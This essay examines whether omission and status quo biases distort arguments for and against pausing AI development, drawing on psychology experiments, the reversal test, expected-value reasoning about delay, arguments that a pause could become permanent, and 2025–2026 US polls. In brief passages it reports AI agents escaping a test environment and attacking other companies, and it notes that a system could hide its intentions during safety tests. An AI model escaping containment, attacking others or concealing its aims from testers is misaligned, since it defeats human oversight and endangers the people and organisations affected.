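Foot might defend the reluctance to vaccinate. Ritov and Baron call it a bias because nobody knows in advance which children are vulnerable, so the vaccine improves every child's chances and every child has reason to want it. This argument is harder to apply to AI because an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old know they have different amounts to lose from a pause, so there may be no choice that is better for both.

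In a second experiment, 28 students answered for their own child and for a law covering all children. The researchers varied what the students knew about the vaccine or the disease, a type of flu that killed 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children in every version. The table gives the average death rate per 10,000 vaccinated children that students would accept.

| What the students learned | Own child | Law |
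|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Only some children can die from the flu | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Only some children can die from the vaccine | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| A body chemical makes some children vulnerable to the vaccine | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| The vaccine kills nobody but sometimes fails | 7.1 | 6.8 |

Students were more reluctant to vaccinate when they knew that some children were vulnerable to the vaccine, even though no available test could identify those children and parents therefore couldn't act on the information. The same kind of information about the flu had no significant effect. The students seem to have worried about unanswered questions only when these concerned the option that required action. If the same is true of AI, people who think of a pause as the action will worry about its unknown effects, and people who think of building as the action will worry about what the new system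 might do.

### Criticism and replication

*Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (Connolly and Reb, 2003) challenged this research, and *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) summarises the criticisms. Vaccination involves strong beliefs about life and death, and some people may refuse to consider any option that could kill a child. Balancing one small probability against another is also difficult, so researchers might learn more by asking whether people would vaccinate. Finally, the bias might appear only when people see the act and the omission side by side.

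Some of Ritov and Baron's own results support the complaint about numbers. They asked 40 students how many children in 100,000 the flu would have to kill before they would vaccinate. When the vaccine killed 10, the average answer was 2,584, or 258 times as many. When it killed 1,000, the average was 10,693, or about 11 times as many. Someone who thinks causing a death is, say, twice as bad as allowing one would give the same ratio each time. A few very high answers may have raised these averages, or the students may have been guessing.

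According to Jamison and colleagues, Baron and Ritov (2004) replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* that omission bias was unlikely to disappear just because people were aware of the comparison. In later work, they also defended showing both endings together, because people can then see that the intention is the same.

Jamison and colleagues tested this by repeating the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans, each of whom saw only one ending of each story. Participants still rated the harmful acts as more immoral than the omissions, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person who read about the act would give a harsher rating than one who read about the omission about 63 per cent of the time. So the bias does not depend on vaccines or on side-by-side comparison.

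But Baron and Ritov were also partly right. People who read about an act thought the character intended the harm more than people who read about an omission did, by 0.28 standard deviations in one story and 0.58 in the other. Intention is a legitimate reason for blame, so some of the difference in blame may be reasonable.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 results from 21 samples. The average omission bias was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Some tests suggested that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones, in which case the true effect is smaller. The effect was stronger for blame than for decisions, as in the original experiments by Spranca and colleagues.

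*Are actions better than inactions* (Sunderrajan, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments in which participants rated actions more favourably than inactions and chose them more often, mainly because they expected actions to turn out well. Omission bias, by contrast, appears when people are thinking about harm. An AI company may therefore benefit from being seen to act if it describes its work as curing diseases, but would not if its system has injured people.

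### Preferring the existing option

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave decision problems to 486 students of business and public policy. Some students read that one of the options was already in place, while others read no such description. In one version of a budget problem, the only options were a 60–40 split and an even split. When neither was described as already in place, 46 per cent of students chose 60–40, compared with 61 per cent when 60–40 was the existing split and 24 per cent when the even split was.

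Fewer than 25 students saw each of these versions, so the individual percentages are unreliable, but the pattern held across most of the problems. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised it with an equation. If a share N of people would choose an option on an equal footing, the share who choose it as the status quo is about

0.17 + 0.83N.

Making an option the status quo raises the share of people who choose it from 50 per cent to about 59 per cent, or from 10 per cent to about 25 per cent. With only two options, a bias of this size can decide a close vote but cannot turn a small minority into a majority.

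In another task, closer to public policy, 188 students played a water commissioner deciding how much water a town should get during a drought. Each learned that the previous commissioner had allocated 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet. Their average allocations were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet, respectively. Giving weight to the earlier figure may have been partly sensible, since the previous commissioner could have known something the students did not.

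The students had no money at stake, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found a substantial bias in the health plans that Harvard employees chose and in how university teachers invested their pensions. More recently, Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four of the original problems in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans (*Revisiting status quo bias*). They found strong support for the bias in three of the four problems, including the budget problem.

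In most of these problems, keeping the existing option also meant doing nothing. *Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) separated the two with scenarios in which things would change unless someone acted. People still preferred inaction, even though it led to change. At least part of apparent status quo bias is therefore omission bias. AI resembles these scenarios because capabilities will keep rising unless someone stops the companies. The result suggests that a legislator might let them rise even if she would rather keep today's systems.

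### Accountable decisions about a risky drug

Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (1994) reports the experiment closest to a decision on whether to allow or halt a technology. Participants judged whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. The researchers varied the drug's expected risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants were accountable for their judgements.

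Participants accepted a drug more readily when its side effects were less likely or its benefits were larger. They also tolerated less risk from a new drug than from one already on sale, and less when they felt accountable for their judgement.

Accountable participants were also more likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else when a new drug carried a moderate or high risk, even though it would save many more people than it would kill. They also thought about the problem in more complex ways, so their delay was not due to carelessness.

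Accountability made people less willing to approve a drug with large net benefits, and it can also make other errors worse. In an earlier experiment, described in *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found that irrelevant details weakened people's use of relevant evidence more when they were accountable for their predictions. Reviewing this research in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) concluded that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending on the circumstances.

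Tetlock and Boettger explain the drug result by two tendencies that reinforce each other. One is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. If the baseline is a market without the drug, deaths from side effects are losses and the lives it saves are gains. The other is fear of blame, because approval would harm identifiable people.

*The omission strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) argues that people choose omissions because others condemn omissions less. If so, some officials who delay a drug may privately think it should be on sale.

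For AI, this fear of blame could help either side, depending on what the law allows by default. If companies need a licence before they can train a new system, much as a drug needs approval before it can be sold, an official who keeps putting off her decision prevents the training. If companies need no licence, training continues while she delays. A pause would then be the change, and its most identifiable victims would be the companies' employees and investors.

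The experiment also suggests that officials would accept more risk from an AI system already in use than from an equally dangerous new one. That would favour today's chatbots over the next generation of models, much as a pause on new training would.

The replications by Jamison and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues did not include the drug task, so they do not show how large the effect of accountability is. Tetlock and Boettger warn against calling every such choice a bias, because a choice that looks irrational in one ethical or political framework can be reasonable in another. An official who believes that the state must not kill some citizens to save more can reject the drug without misjudging the numbers.

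### Regret after a bad outcome

Earlier research had found that people expect to regret a harmful action more than a harmful inaction. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) showed in four experiments that this depends on earlier outcomes. Participants thought the person who acted would feel more regret when earlier outcomes had been good or were unknown, but thought the person who did nothing would feel more regret when earlier outcomes had been bad.

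In a hypothetical case, two football teams lose badly. One coach then changes his players, the other keeps the same team, and both teams lose again. The coach who changed nothing has more reason to regret his choice, because he had a warning. The researchers argue that after a bad result, action becomes the normal response, so doing nothing has to be justified.

These experiments did not test attitudes to AI, but they suggest that after a widely reported incident, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, more people should expect to regret doing nothing if a worse incident follows. That should make them more willing to support intervention. OpenAI's decision to pause its training after the attack fits this prediction, but the company also had a practical reason to pause, since its agents had escaped a test environment.

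The prediction leaves open which intervention people would support. They might want a pause, or they might want better AI defences as quickly as possible. If the bad news were instead that China had overtaken the United States, American officials might feel they had to speed up.

Other research on regret makes the prediction less certain. In the tennis and witness stories, Jamison and colleagues found that participants expected slightly more regret from inaction than from action, by 0.18 to 0.26 standard deviations, although nothing bad had happened beforehand. But the characters wanted to do harm, so participants may have thought the characters would regret not doing more to cause it.

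Older research found that people regret actions more at first and inactions more in the long run. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a mixed result from 2022. That replication supported the pattern in three studies, with weaker effects, but not in another.

People can also keep doing nothing because they did nothing before, an effect called inaction inertia. For example, a shopper who missed a half-price sale may refuse a 20 per cent discount that she would otherwise have taken. *Inaction Inertia Effect* (Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in Brazil, though in one scenario the effect explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in answers. A government that ignored calls for a pause in 2023 might dismiss a later pause as too late, even if it would still help.

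For company leaders, continuing a project can count as an action. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) treated persisting with a failing project as an error of commission and abandoning a promising one too early as an error of omission. The two errors had different effects on whether managers persisted with a later project. Personal responsibility for a project may also matter. A 1976 experiment suggested that people put more money into a failing project if they had chosen it themselves, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for this. If the result extends to AI, an executive who approved a training run may be a poor judge of when to stop it.

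### From invented stories to AI policy

Ritov and Baron told their participants exactly how many children would die with and without the vaccine. No one can give a legislator such figures for AI. If she votes against a pause because she thinks the risk is tiny, her vote isn't evidence of omission bias, even if she is wrong about the risk. A 1994 survey of magazine readers has a similar problem. The 43 respondents who had refused or would refuse whooping cough vaccine for their children were more likely to believe that vaccinating was the more dangerous choice, which may explain some of their reluctance.

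The stories also specify what happens if nobody acts, such as the patient keeping the infection or the drug staying off the market. In AI policy, the two sides disagree about this baseline, so a researcher who chooses a baseline for an experiment also chooses which side appears to be acting.

In most of the experiments, one person's choice settles the outcome. A parent who refuses a vaccine, for example, prevents any death from its side effects in her family. The leaders of an AI company, by contrast, might keep building only because they expect their rivals to, as in Grace's game, and their choice would then look the same as status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought that working in an organisation could add to the pressure to keep things as they are. Their students answered a questionnaire alone and did not face that added pressure.

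## Whether either side's reasoning is biased

Many participants in these experiments favoured omissions and existing options, but that doesn't show that any particular argument about AI is biased. To show bias, a critic has to find a judgement that changes when only the label of "action" or "default" changes, and rule out a good reason for the change. For example, a minister's decision would depend on the label if she rejected a one-year halt to AI training when her officials called it a new ban, but approved an otherwise identical halt when they called it an extension of existing licensing rules.

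Neither disliking AI nor wanting it quickly is a bias in this sense. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, traces the dispute over precaution partly to different standards of evidence and different priorities among risks. Five speakers, for example, argued that threats such as nuclear weapons and climate change should take priority over the risk of an AI takeover. They may be mistaken, but their argument doesn't depend on which policy counts as the default.

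### The reversal test

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, looked for a way to detect status quo bias in debates about using technology to raise human intelligence. Their test has four steps:

1. Find someone who thinks that changing a quantity, such as average intelligence, would have bad results overall.
2. Ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also have bad results.
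3. If the answer is yes, ask why the present level is better than the levels on either side.
4. If there is no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning behind the test is that only a few of the many values a quantity can take are local optima, meaning levels from which a small move either way makes things worse. It would therefore be a coincidence if the present level were one. Someone who gives a good explanation of why the present level is a local optimum passes the test.

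People who want change also pass the test. Bostrom and Ord mention the philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects to parents gaining more control over their children's traits and seems to think they should have less control than they do now. Pause advocates likewise think faster AI progress would be worse and slower progress would be better. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, an informal vote on a forum where many people worry about AI, the most popular option was an immediate global pause, and slow progress also had strong support. Accelerationists pass too, since they hold the opposite view. The test is hardest for people who want the speed to stay the same, because they have to explain why today's speed is right.

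Pause advocates have a harder time justifying the level of capability at which they would stop. The 2023 letter called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. If an advocate thought then that anything stronger was too dangerous, and now wants to keep the much stronger models of 2026 but allow nothing beyond them, her limit has moved with the status quo. She could explain that people have since used these models and learned what they do, but she would then have to admit that her earlier limit was too strict, or say which harms since 2023 show it was right.

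The test is also less conclusive for large changes because, as Bostrom and Ord note, a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. It is suspicious to think AI is arriving in exactly the right year, but much less so to think the best level of capability lies somewhere between today's models and a system that outperforms all of humanity.

Their second version, the double reversal test, is for people who already have a reason for keeping things as they are, such as the disruption a change would cause. In their example, a poison in the water supply will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. Scientists have a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount, and most people would want to use it. Years later the poison clears, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning unless somebody intervenes. Hardly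 anyone would put the poison back. Leaving the water clean has the same result as giving the treatment to people who were never poisoned, so anyone who would leave it clean has a strong reason to favour the treatment even without the poison.

Suppose an earthquake destroys several chip factories, which would delay the next generation of AI systems by a year, and governments subsidise AI companies to keep them on schedule. If the subsidies continue after the factories reopen, the systems will arrive a year earlier than planned. Someone who would leave the subsidies in place has a reason to support them even without an earthquake.

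The example can also be reversed. Suppose a discovery halves the computation needed to train a model, and governments limit training so that the systems still arrive when originally expected. The discovery then turns out not to work for larger models. Someone who would keep the limits anyway has a reason to support a slowdown today.

A third person might cancel the subsidies and lift the limits, to keep to the old schedule in both cases. She can defend this if she has a specific reason to value the schedule, such as evidence that it gives safety researchers just enough time. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar defence of keeping human height as it is, because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of today's size, and nobody would gain much if everyone were four inches taller.

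Both tests assess only the consequences of a choice. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether doing harm and allowing it differ morally in themselves, so someone who agrees with Foot that they do can fail their test without being irrational. In *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, Birch (2008) objected to their test and to what he saw as economic thinking in their ethics.

### A year faster or a year slower

Two people in an online discussion disagreed about how much existential risk a year of AI progress is worth. One estimated about 0.1 percentage points, after allowing for wars and other upheavals that might happen during a delay. The other doubted that any government would accept a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, and guessed that society's limit was nearer 0.01 per cent.

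A government might refuse to speed AI up by a year if that raised the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and also refuse to slow it down by a year if that lowered the risk by the same amount. One argument is that status quo bias might explain both refusals.

Let V be the value of getting AI a year sooner, measured in percentage points of extinction risk, and assume for now that losing a year is as bad as gaining one is good. The government should refuse the acceleration if V is below 0.1 and refuse the delay if V is above 0.1. V cannot be both, so one of the refusals must be a mistake.

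A cost of changing the schedule could make both refusals reasonable. Companies might have to break contracts, for example, or governments might have to set up a new inspectorate. If this cost is c, measured in the same units, the government can consistently refuse both changes when

0.1 − c < V < 0.1 + c.

If c is 0.02 points, V must lie between 0.08 and 0.12. A government that uses a small value of c to justify both refusals must therefore believe that V is very close to 0.1, which is surprisingly precise given that nobody has measured V.

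The two years could also differ in value. Hospitals and employers might be ready for new AI systems in 2030 but not in 2029, so getting the systems a year early would help them little, while a year's delay would hurt them a lot. If true, this is a good reason. A different risk estimate would not be, because the example fixes the change in risk at 0.1 points in both directions.

Someone who accepts one change and refuses the other has no such problem, because their position doesn't require the present schedule to be special. A person who expects AI to end nearly all deaths, and who counts only people now alive, would accept the acceleration and refuse the delay, because she values the year at far more than 0.1 points in the break-even calculation for a one-year delay. Someone who thinks mainly of future generations might do the opposite.

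### Blame for not funding AI sooner

Critics can ask accelerationists who blame a pause for patients' deaths about the deaths they themselves did nothing to prevent. If a law that delays AI by a year kills the patients AI would have saved in that year, then an investor who could have sped up AI by a year in 2010 but bought office buildings instead seems to have killed just as many.

An accelerationist could accept this conclusion, but then almost everyone with savings in 2010 shares some of the guilt, and "murder" applies to ordinary behavior. He is more likely to distinguish forcing people to stop useful work from declining to pay for it, as he did with the surgeon and the gun. But then he, too, thinks interfering is worse than failing to help, so he can't call it a bias when a pause advocate says that endangering people is worse than failing to cure them.

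He could also point out that in 2010 hardly anyone knew that money for AI might lead to cures. That excuses the investor, but not an accelerationist who is confident about those cures today. If a year's delay would be a disaster for patients, getting cures a year sooner should be worth a great deal to them, and he should want governments to consider paying for it. He may object to taxes on principle, or he may think that more money would no longer speed up progress. Without a reason like these, he is treating today's schedule as special, just as the government that refused both changes did.

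### Fear of the new and faith in progress

Critics of pause advocates often say that people fear any technology they didn't grow up with. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the example of coffee, which people at first considered an unacceptable drug and which some countries banned. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, compares worries about AI with worries that immigrants or rebellious young people will change a society too much. He calls such fears "deep and reasonable", but thinks they are about change in general more than AI.

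In his blog post *This time is always different*, Hanson adds that people who warn of disaster have often blocked a change in some large region, and that those regions have on average done badly as a result. He therefore wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be worse than earlier changes. That is fair, but his evidence comes from regions that could watch their neighbours try the new technology. A reader of the post pointed out that a global pause would leave no such neighbour to show people what benefits they were missing.

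The opposite charge is that people trust new technology too readily. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, uses the term "progress bias" for the forces that drive unwarranted optimism about science and technology, and suggests that they may be as strong as status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord accept that their opponents could accuse them of favouring the new. Pointing to a possible bias on the other side therefore does little to settle the argument unless the critic can show that it changed somebody's judgement.

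Critics can accuse the people who build AI of treating the race between companies as inevitable, so that carrying on doesn't feel like a choice. *Cognitive bias and how to improve sustainable decision making* describes several biases that would have this effect. One is the default effect, a tendency to favour whatever happens if nobody acts. Another is system justification, a tendency to see existing arrangements as fair. The sunk cost fallacy would also push companies to continue because they have already spent billions on data centres.

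But builders may also be right about their rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against a one-country moratorium by citing the Chinese company Alibaba's announced plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. If Chinese companies would continue alone, "we can't stop" may be an accurate judgement. One way to test whether it is also an excuse is to ask an executive whether she would carry on even if she could verify that her rivals had stopped, since a yes would mean the race isn't her reason.

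An executive with shares in her company has a financial motive to find the case for building convincing, whatever the status quo is. That is a reason to check her evidence carefully, but it doesn't make her argument wrong. When a commenter complained that one of Matthew Barnett's sources on nuclear power came from someone in the industry, Barnett similarly considered such conflicts of interest a weak sign of unreliability. Conflicts of interest matter more when outsiders cannot check the evidence, as when a company reports on safety tests that only its own staff have seen.

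### When the two directions really differ

Transition costs are the simplest reason to leave things alone. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system. Few people doubt that it is better than American units, but switching might cost the United States more than it would gain. In AI, a sudden halt might bankrupt suppliers, and a sudden acceleration might leave workers little time to retrain. But transition costs occur once, while the benefits of a better policy can continue for decades, so the costs matter most when the two policies are nearly equally good.

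Irreversibility is more important. If someone can undo a choice, a mistake lasts only until she corrects it. If she can't, it may be worth giving something up to learn more before she chooses.

Suppose a new AI system is worth 100 units if it is safe and −400 if it isn't, and the chance that it is unsafe is 10 per cent. Launching it now has an expected value of

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50.

Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the benefit of a safe system to 95 units, but that its developers can then test it and learn for certain whether it is safe. They launch it only if it passes, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. Waiting is much better than launching at once, even though launching at once already had a positive expected value.

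The gain from waiting depends on what the developers learn. If they learn nothing in a year and launch anyway, the expected value is only 45.5. If they have a test that never rejects a safe system, waiting is worthwhile if the test would catch an unsafe one at least 11 per cent of the time. If they could switch off an unsafe system before it did serious harm, they could launch now and learn from running it instead.

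A person who would delay a launch but not rush one isn't necessarily biased. She may think that a launch, unlike a delay, is final. To show that this is her real reason, she should be able to say what she expects to learn during the delay.

In *This time is always different*, Hanson argues that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. This resembles Belrose's argument that researchers need real systems to study. Hanson's argument is strongest against a pause that stops all new work, and weaker against one that lets researchers keep testing a finished system before anyone releases it.

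Hanson also cites the value of waiting to argue against safety spending and regulation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later. In the magazine *Reason* (2023), he asked why anyone should design controls for future AI systems before knowing how those systems might fail.

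Pause advocates use the same reasoning to argue for postponing the AI systems themselves. Hanson can consistently accept it for regulation and reject it for building AI if experience with AI teaches people what to regulate, and if they would still have time to act on what they learned. The second condition is more doubtful. In a discussion with Barnett, a pause advocate called it foolhardy not to build a "stop button" just because it might never be needed, and thought it would be impossible to build one later. Hanson's argument has also weakened somewhat since 2023, because researchers have now seen AI agents escape from a test environment and attack other companies.

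Uncertainty by itself is a poor reason to refuse a new system, because the unknown effects could also be good. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to a modern human's level, unable to foresee literature or music. Bostrom and Ord conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. But their example makes change look safer than it may be with AI, because the tribe would be improving itself. If it were instead creating a separate, more intelligent species, its members would have good reason to worry about what would happen to them.

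People who worry about unknown effects should worry about those of both choices. The students in the vaccine experiments seem not to have done this. Both advocates and opponents of a pause should ask what an untested treaty or an untested model might do.

### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Opponents of a pause respond to the argument that extinction can't be undone by saying that a pause might never end. Barnett makes this argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose legal restrictions that have no fixed end and delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He argued that a short pause might turn into a long one, but didn't claim that this was very likely.

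Barnett's main example of an extended pause is Germany. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. He also mentions the bans on human cloning and the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which led to a treaty in 1963. But his list includes halts that ended quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA in 1974 and a partial one on genetic screening in 2013.

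He gives several reasons why an AI pause might be hard to end. If governments required companies to prove that a system was safe, they might be unable to do so for decades, because a system could hide its intentions during tests. People who fear for their jobs might also want to keep the pause. And officials who feared a sudden jump in AI capabilities from the hardware overhang might extend the pause again.

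Germany is weaker evidence than it looks. It had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and its government had postponed that phase-out only a few months before Fukushima. The moratorium returned the country to an older policy, and the two reversals in under a year show how quickly a government can change course. Reopening a closed reactor is also expensive, while a company could resume training on chips it still owned.

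The commenters who replied to Barnett focused on other points. One disputed his claim that regulation explains why nuclear power stopped growing in the United States, and instead blamed badly managed construction projects. Another thought governments would feel pressure to end a pause once less strict countries began to catch up.

A third commenter put the chance of a worldwide pause below 1 per cent. The commenter argued that at least ten countries and blocs would have to agree, and that if each had an independent 20 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of all ten doing so would be about one in ten million. The commenter added that AI investors could easily outspend pause advocates on lobbying. But, as someone else replied, governments see much of the same evidence and watch one another, so their decisions are not independent and the true chance could be far higher.

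Barnett himself thought that holding back AI for more than a few decades might require a global police state, because training would become so cheap that small groups could do it in secret. A critic answered that a strong taboo might be enough, as it seems to have been for human cloning. Barnett replied that AI is more profitable than cloning and that software is easy to copy. He may be right, but if AI is that tempting to build, a pause is also less likely to become permanent by accident.

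Some people worry that a pause would collapse, rather than that it would last forever. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing, says that a pause imposed by executive order would be bad if enforcement were patchy, research on chips and algorithms continued, and the next party in power was likely to overturn it. An opponent can reasonably fear both outcomes, but since the same pause can't both collapse and last forever, they have to weight each loss by its probability instead of counting both in full.

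Even a small chance of a very long pause can matter. If a pause planned for one year has a 10 per cent chance of lasting 30 years, its average length is 3.9 years. If the losses grow in proportion to its length and the extra years bring no extra safety, the pause has to remove nearly four times as much risk to be worthwhile as one certain to last only a year.

A permanent pause would deprive humanity of whatever AI could have offered, which might itself count as an existential catastrophe. Barnett considers that outcome not particularly plausible. Every later generation would also have to keep choosing the pause, while one failure is enough for extinction. So there is a good reason to treat extinction as more final than a pause, though not to treat a pause as harmless.

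Advocates can reduce the danger by saying in advance what would end the pause. *Pause For Thought* describes a proposal to pause until governments have prepared for AI, for example by setting up an agency like the drug regulator to monitor the most advanced models. Hanson doubts that any committee would ever give permission, since those with the power to block a change have typically blocked it indefinitely. Drug regulators are a counterexample because they approve new drugs every year, though they approve individual products rather than a whole technology.

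### Questions that would expose a bias

| Argument | Possible bias | Question that would expose it | Reason that would clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should continue at its present speed | Status quo bias | Would a slightly slower or slightly faster schedule really be worse? | Evidence that today's speed suits safety research or the economy better than either |
| Today's models are fine, but stronger ones are too dangerous | Attachment to the present level | Did you say the same about weaker models in 2023? | Experience showing that today's models are safe enough, and a specific danger in stronger ones |
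| Nobody knows what an untested system will do | Worrying about the unknowns of only one choice | Do you worry as much about the unknown effects of a pause? | The possible losses from the system are larger or harder to undo |
| A pause kills patients | Treating the present schedule as what patients are owed | Did people who failed to fund AI in 2010 kill patients too? | A moral difference between stopping others and not helping, applied to both sides |
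| Rivals will build it anyway | Treating the race as natural | Would you stop if you could verify that they had stopped? | Good evidence that they would continue |
| We have spent too much to stop now | Sunk cost fallacy | Would you start this project today? | The benefits still to come exceed the costs still to come |
| We should wait until we know more | Using the value of waiting for only one side | Would you wait before regulating as well as before building? | One of the two steps is harder to undo, or teaches people more |
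| A temporary pause would become permanent | Fearing only one kind of lock-in | Do you worry as much that AI could become impossible to stop? | Evidence about how often such halts outlast their purpose |
| The pause should last until AI is safe | Attachment to a world without stronger AI | What result would persuade you to end it? | A stated test that a safe system could pass |

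## What polls find on pausing or slowing AI

In most American polls of 2025 and 2026, people who wanted AI to develop more slowly or carefully outnumbered those who wanted it to develop faster. But pollsters asked different questions, from whether AI is moving too fast to whether anyone should ever build superhuman AI, and a person can answer yes to one and no to another.

### What the questions measure

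Some polls ask about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC) on whether AI in the United States is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question for The Economist. A Fox News poll asked voters about the "use" of AI, according to *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026). RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the full result.

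Poll respondents who say AI is moving "too fast" aren't endorsing a policy. A nurse might mean that her hospital introduced AI software before teaching staff to use it, and a halt to training new models would not help her.

In an AP-NORC poll, only 27 per cent of Americans said the pace of AI development was about right, so most do not prefer the existing speed. They may still have a status quo bias towards today's level of AI, which would lead them to call any further progress too fast.

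Other pollsters use a forced choice, in which respondents must pick one of two statements. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) summarises a Harris poll for Axios that offered a choice between getting AI right, even if that slows progress, and advancing rapidly despite errors. Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Both questions tie each speed to a reason, so the answers don't show what people think about speed alone. For example, neither Fox News option fits a voter who believes that careful development is the best way to beat China.

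Some polls ask about slowing AI, which is closer to a policy question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll that asked about both slowing and stopping AI. The polling company Ipsos asked whether development needs to slow down, and the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) includes the result in a collection of AI polls.

Two surveys asked about a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports responses to a proposed pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, which would last until stronger regulations were in place. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, asked about an immediate pause until safety is proven. Congress could end Verasight's pause by passing a law. The institute's pause is closer to a ban than the word "pause" suggests, because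 AI might never be proven safe.

| Type | Sponsor and date | Sample (US) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026, in Labow | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| Pace | The Economist, 29 May–1 June 2026, in YouGov | Adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 65%, about right 22%, too slowly 1% |
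| Pace | Fox News, January 2026, in RealClearPolling | Registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |
| Speed or care | Axios Harris, 2025, in The Daily Beast | Adults | Get AI right, even if slower, or advance rapidly despite errors? | Get it right 77%, rapid 23% |
| Speed or care | Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid to stay ahead of countries like China? | Careful about 80%, rapid about 20% |
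| Slowdown | CBS News, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down rather than stop it; very few would stop it completely |
| Slowdown | Ipsos, March 2026, in Public Citizen | Adults | Does the development of AI need to slow down? | 66% agree |
| Pause | Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place? | Favour 67%, oppose 16%, not sure 17% |
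| Pause until proof of safety | Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025, in Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two thirds support |
| Ban | Future of Life Institute, same survey | 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | Never 30%, only once it is confirmed safe and controllable 34%, through normal business or as fast as possible 16% |

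Support for a ban depends heavily on what the ban would cover and whether it could end. The first two answers in the last row add up to 64 per cent who would forbid superhuman AI for now, much as the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, but fewer than half of them would forbid it forever. The CBS respondents who rejected a complete stop were thinking about AI as a whole, including the chatbots many of them already use.

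In a University of Wisconsin–Madison poll (2026), 49.5 per cent of respondents disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits. This was a moral question rather than a policy one, so a person could disagree and still want to prohibit one type of AI.

### Why the numbers do not form a trend

In date order, 2026 polls on the pace of AI appear to show alarm rising and then falling. Fox News found 59 per cent saying "too quickly" in January. An Economist/YouGov poll found 71 per cent in mid-May, as Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports. The figure was 65 per cent at the start of June and 64 per cent for AP-NORC in September.

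But Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI, while the other pollsters asked all adults about its progress. The two Economist/YouGov polls were only a few weeks apart, so the six-point drop between them may have more to do with who happened to answer than with people changing their minds. The final one-point drop is well within AP-NORC's 2.9-point margin of error.

Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. In the Axios Harris and Fox News forced-choice questions, nearly 80 per cent picked the slower option. In AP-NORC's poll, which also let people say that the pace was about right, 64 per cent said it was too fast. Among those who called it too fast or too slow, 89 per cent said too fast. Leaving out people who weren't sure raises Verasight's figure from 67 to 80 per cent.

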